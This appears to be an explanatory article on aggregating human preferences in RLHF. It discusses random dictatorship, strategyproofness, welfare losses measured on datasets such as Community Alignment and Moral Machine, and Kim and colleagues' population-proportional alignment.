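Ordinary RLHF amounts to a random dictatorship if raters always choose the answer they prefer and each rater has the same weight on every prompt. This is because fitting adjusts the model until its answers have, on average, the same features as the answers the raters chose.

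The first condition is more fragile, because a rater with a mild preference can exaggerate it by always choosing the same kind of answer. If one of 100 raters would honestly choose plain answers 60% of the time but instead chooses them every time, the pooled figure rises by 0.4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting a rater always gains by exaggerating further.

The second condition fails if, for instance, doctors label most of the medical prompts. Doctors then have more influence on medicine than on other subjects, so the result is no longer a random dictatorship. It is still strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer, because it belongs to a wider family of rules that hold a separate vote on each query. A developer could settle each query by majority, by a two-thirds requirement, or by giving each answer a probability equal to its share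 of the votes. All of these are strategyproof, provided an extra vote for an answer never lowers its chances. A vote on one query has no effect on any other, so a rater can't give up one query to win another, as free-riders do under Phragmén's rule.

Majority voting on each query still shuts out minorities. Choosing each answer with probability equal to its vote share gives a 40% minority its preferred answer 40% of the time on any query where it disagrees with the rest.

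### What random dictatorship costs in practice

The table shows how much total benefit random dictatorship loses, compared with the best possible model, on the four sets of real choices mentioned earlier. The majority's lead is the gap between the two sides, so an 80 to 20 split is a lead of 60 points, and the table gives the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to each person's choices, and the last column shows how often those preferences correctly predicted other choices held back for testing.

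| Choices about | Majority's average lead | Loss of total benefit | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% | 88% |
| Language-model answers (Community Alignment) | 60 points | 26.0% | 75% |
| Who should get donated food | 52 points | 31.0% | 80% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine) | 41 points | 41.8% | 60% |

Only 19 people made the choices about food, compared with 2,387 for language-model answers.

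The loss is larger where people disagree more. Suppose 100 people care equally about a prompt and split 80 to 20. Always choosing the majority's answer satisfies 80 people, 30 more than a coin toss would on average. A lottery chooses that answer 80% of the time, so it satisfies 68 people on average. That is only 18 more than the coin toss, a loss of 40% of the possible gain. The loss in Community Alignment was smaller, probably because prompts with broad agreement contributed more of the total.

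These figures may overstate the loss, because errors in estimating people's preferences can look like disagreement among people. This is a particular concern for the Moral Machine, where the fitted preferences predicted choices only a little better than chance. The researchers also calculated the losses from the fitted preferences without training a language model. Training a real model usually changes the features as well as their weights, and the guarantees then hold only approximately.

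In the worst case, the loss has no limit. Suppose 90 raters slightly prefer answer A, and the other 10 prefer B a hundred times as strongly. B is much better in total, but random dictatorship chooses A 90% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Majority voting does worse still, since it always chooses A. Any rule that did better would have to rely on what the 10 say about how strongly they feel, which would give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

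Random dictatorship doesn't guarantee a good result for each person either. Someone who disagrees with 80% of raters on most prompts gets their preferred answer 20% of the time, while a coin toss would give it to them half the time. In the Community Alignment data, some raters did worse than a coin toss under random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF, and the model with the highest total benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a minimum benefit for every rater. The minimum lowered the average benefit, mainly because of a few raters whose minimum was hard to meet. The method also relies on what raters say would harm them, so it might reward misreporting.

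### When the developer has only pooled comparisons

Random dictatorship requires knowing how many people favour each answer, and pooled comparisons don't always show this. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that different populations can produce identical comparison data. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison ends 50 to 50, and A is the favourite of half the raters. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every comparison still ends 50 to 50, but A is nobody's favourite.

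This is consistent with Wojtowicz and colleagues' result because their model always chooses between two answers, so the comparison shows how many people favour each. A chatbot has many more possible answers to each prompt.

Kim and colleagues therefore settle for approximate proportionality. They compare their approach with RLHF and with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a method that looks for a model whose answers no other model can beat in head-to-head comparisons. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, both methods in their basic form give that answer every time, and a shift of two percentage points among the raters would reverse the result. Kim and colleagues propose two conditions:

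- **Population-proportional alignment.** Each answer's probability must be at least a certain fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. A fraction of 1 means exact proportionality.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** If a share w of raters rank an answer first, they cannot raise its probability above γ₁w + γ₂ by misreporting together. Here γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1, so only a group that includes everyone can make its answer certain.

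Pooled comparisons at least give an upper bound on each group's size. Raters whose favourite is A choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the smallest share A receives against any other answer. This suggests a rule that gives each answer a probability in proportion to its smallest share. If raters split 51 to 49 between two answers, the probabilities are 51% and 49%.

With three answers, a group can gain under this rule by misreporting its ranking. Suppose 40% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, A, C, and 30% rank them C, B, A. The worst results are 40% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C, so the rule gives A 31%, B 46% and C 23%. If the first group falsely ranks C above B, B's worst result falls to 30% and A's probability rises to 40%. C, the group's least favourite answer, also rises to 30%, so the group benefits only if it cares mostly about A.

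Under this rule, a group with share w cannot push its favourite above 1/(2 − w). The favourite's worst result is at most 1, and the other answers' worst results add up to at least 1 − w, because each is at least the share of raters who honestly rank that answer first. The rule therefore meets the manipulability condition with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2. The limit is 62.5% for the group in the example and 53% for a group with a 10% share, so it allows a small group far more than its share.

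Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their condition limits how over-represented a group can become but doesn't remove an individual's incentive to lie. They tested their training method on recommendation tasks and language models, and report that it worked on both and scaled to the larger models. They also offer a setting that gives up some proportionality to favour an answer that beats every other head to head.

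### Choices that shares do not suit

If a model splits its answers 60 to 40 on a moral question, a user who asks twice has a 48% chance of getting both positions. Wojtowicz and colleagues regard this randomness as a form of compromise between people, but it may look like unreliability to the person asking. It hardly matters for emojis, but it would be hard to defend in advice about a medical decision, where two people with the same problem could get opposite answers. A developer could run the lottery once per user, which would keep each user's answers consistent, but different users could still get different answers.

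The shares are also easy to lose after training. Developers often set a model to always give its most probable answer, which turns a 60–40 split into 100–0. The minority then has a share of the model's probabilities but no influence on what users see.

*Fair mixing* recommends dividing influence for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as scheduling a club's meetings. For rare, high-stakes decisions, it describes the traditional view that a single outcome is best and a lottery only second best. Safety rules are a good example of such decisions. If 90% of participants want the model to refuse a dangerous request and it refuses 90% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

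Dividing influence among a fixed list of principles is also difficult because the theory measures a participant's benefit by the total share of the perspectives they approve. If everyone approves "be honest", giving that principle 100% of the influence makes everyone's total 100%, so every efficient rule must give all the influence to principles with unanimous support. But participants who approve ten principles usually want all ten, not a model trained on honesty alone, and their total share doesn't depend on whether they get them all. The problem would be serious in a project like Anthropic's, where people agreed on most statements.

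A developer could instead fill whole seats by lottery, drawing one participant and letting their ballot fill all 20. This is strategyproof if a fixed order decides which principles get seats when the participant approves more than 20. But a 40% minority then has a 40% chance of choosing everything and a 60% chance of choosing nothing, and because the developer trains the model only once, later draws can't balance the result.

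Drawing a new participant for each seat would spread the seats more evenly, although a 5% minority would still have a 36% chance of filling none of the 20 seats. It would also bring back free-riding. Suppose a participant approves a and b, and the rule fills their seat with the first principle in a fixed order that they approve and that isn't yet on the list. If they are drawn first, an honest ballot selects a. If they leave a off their ballot, their seat goes to b, and someone drawn later will probably add a.
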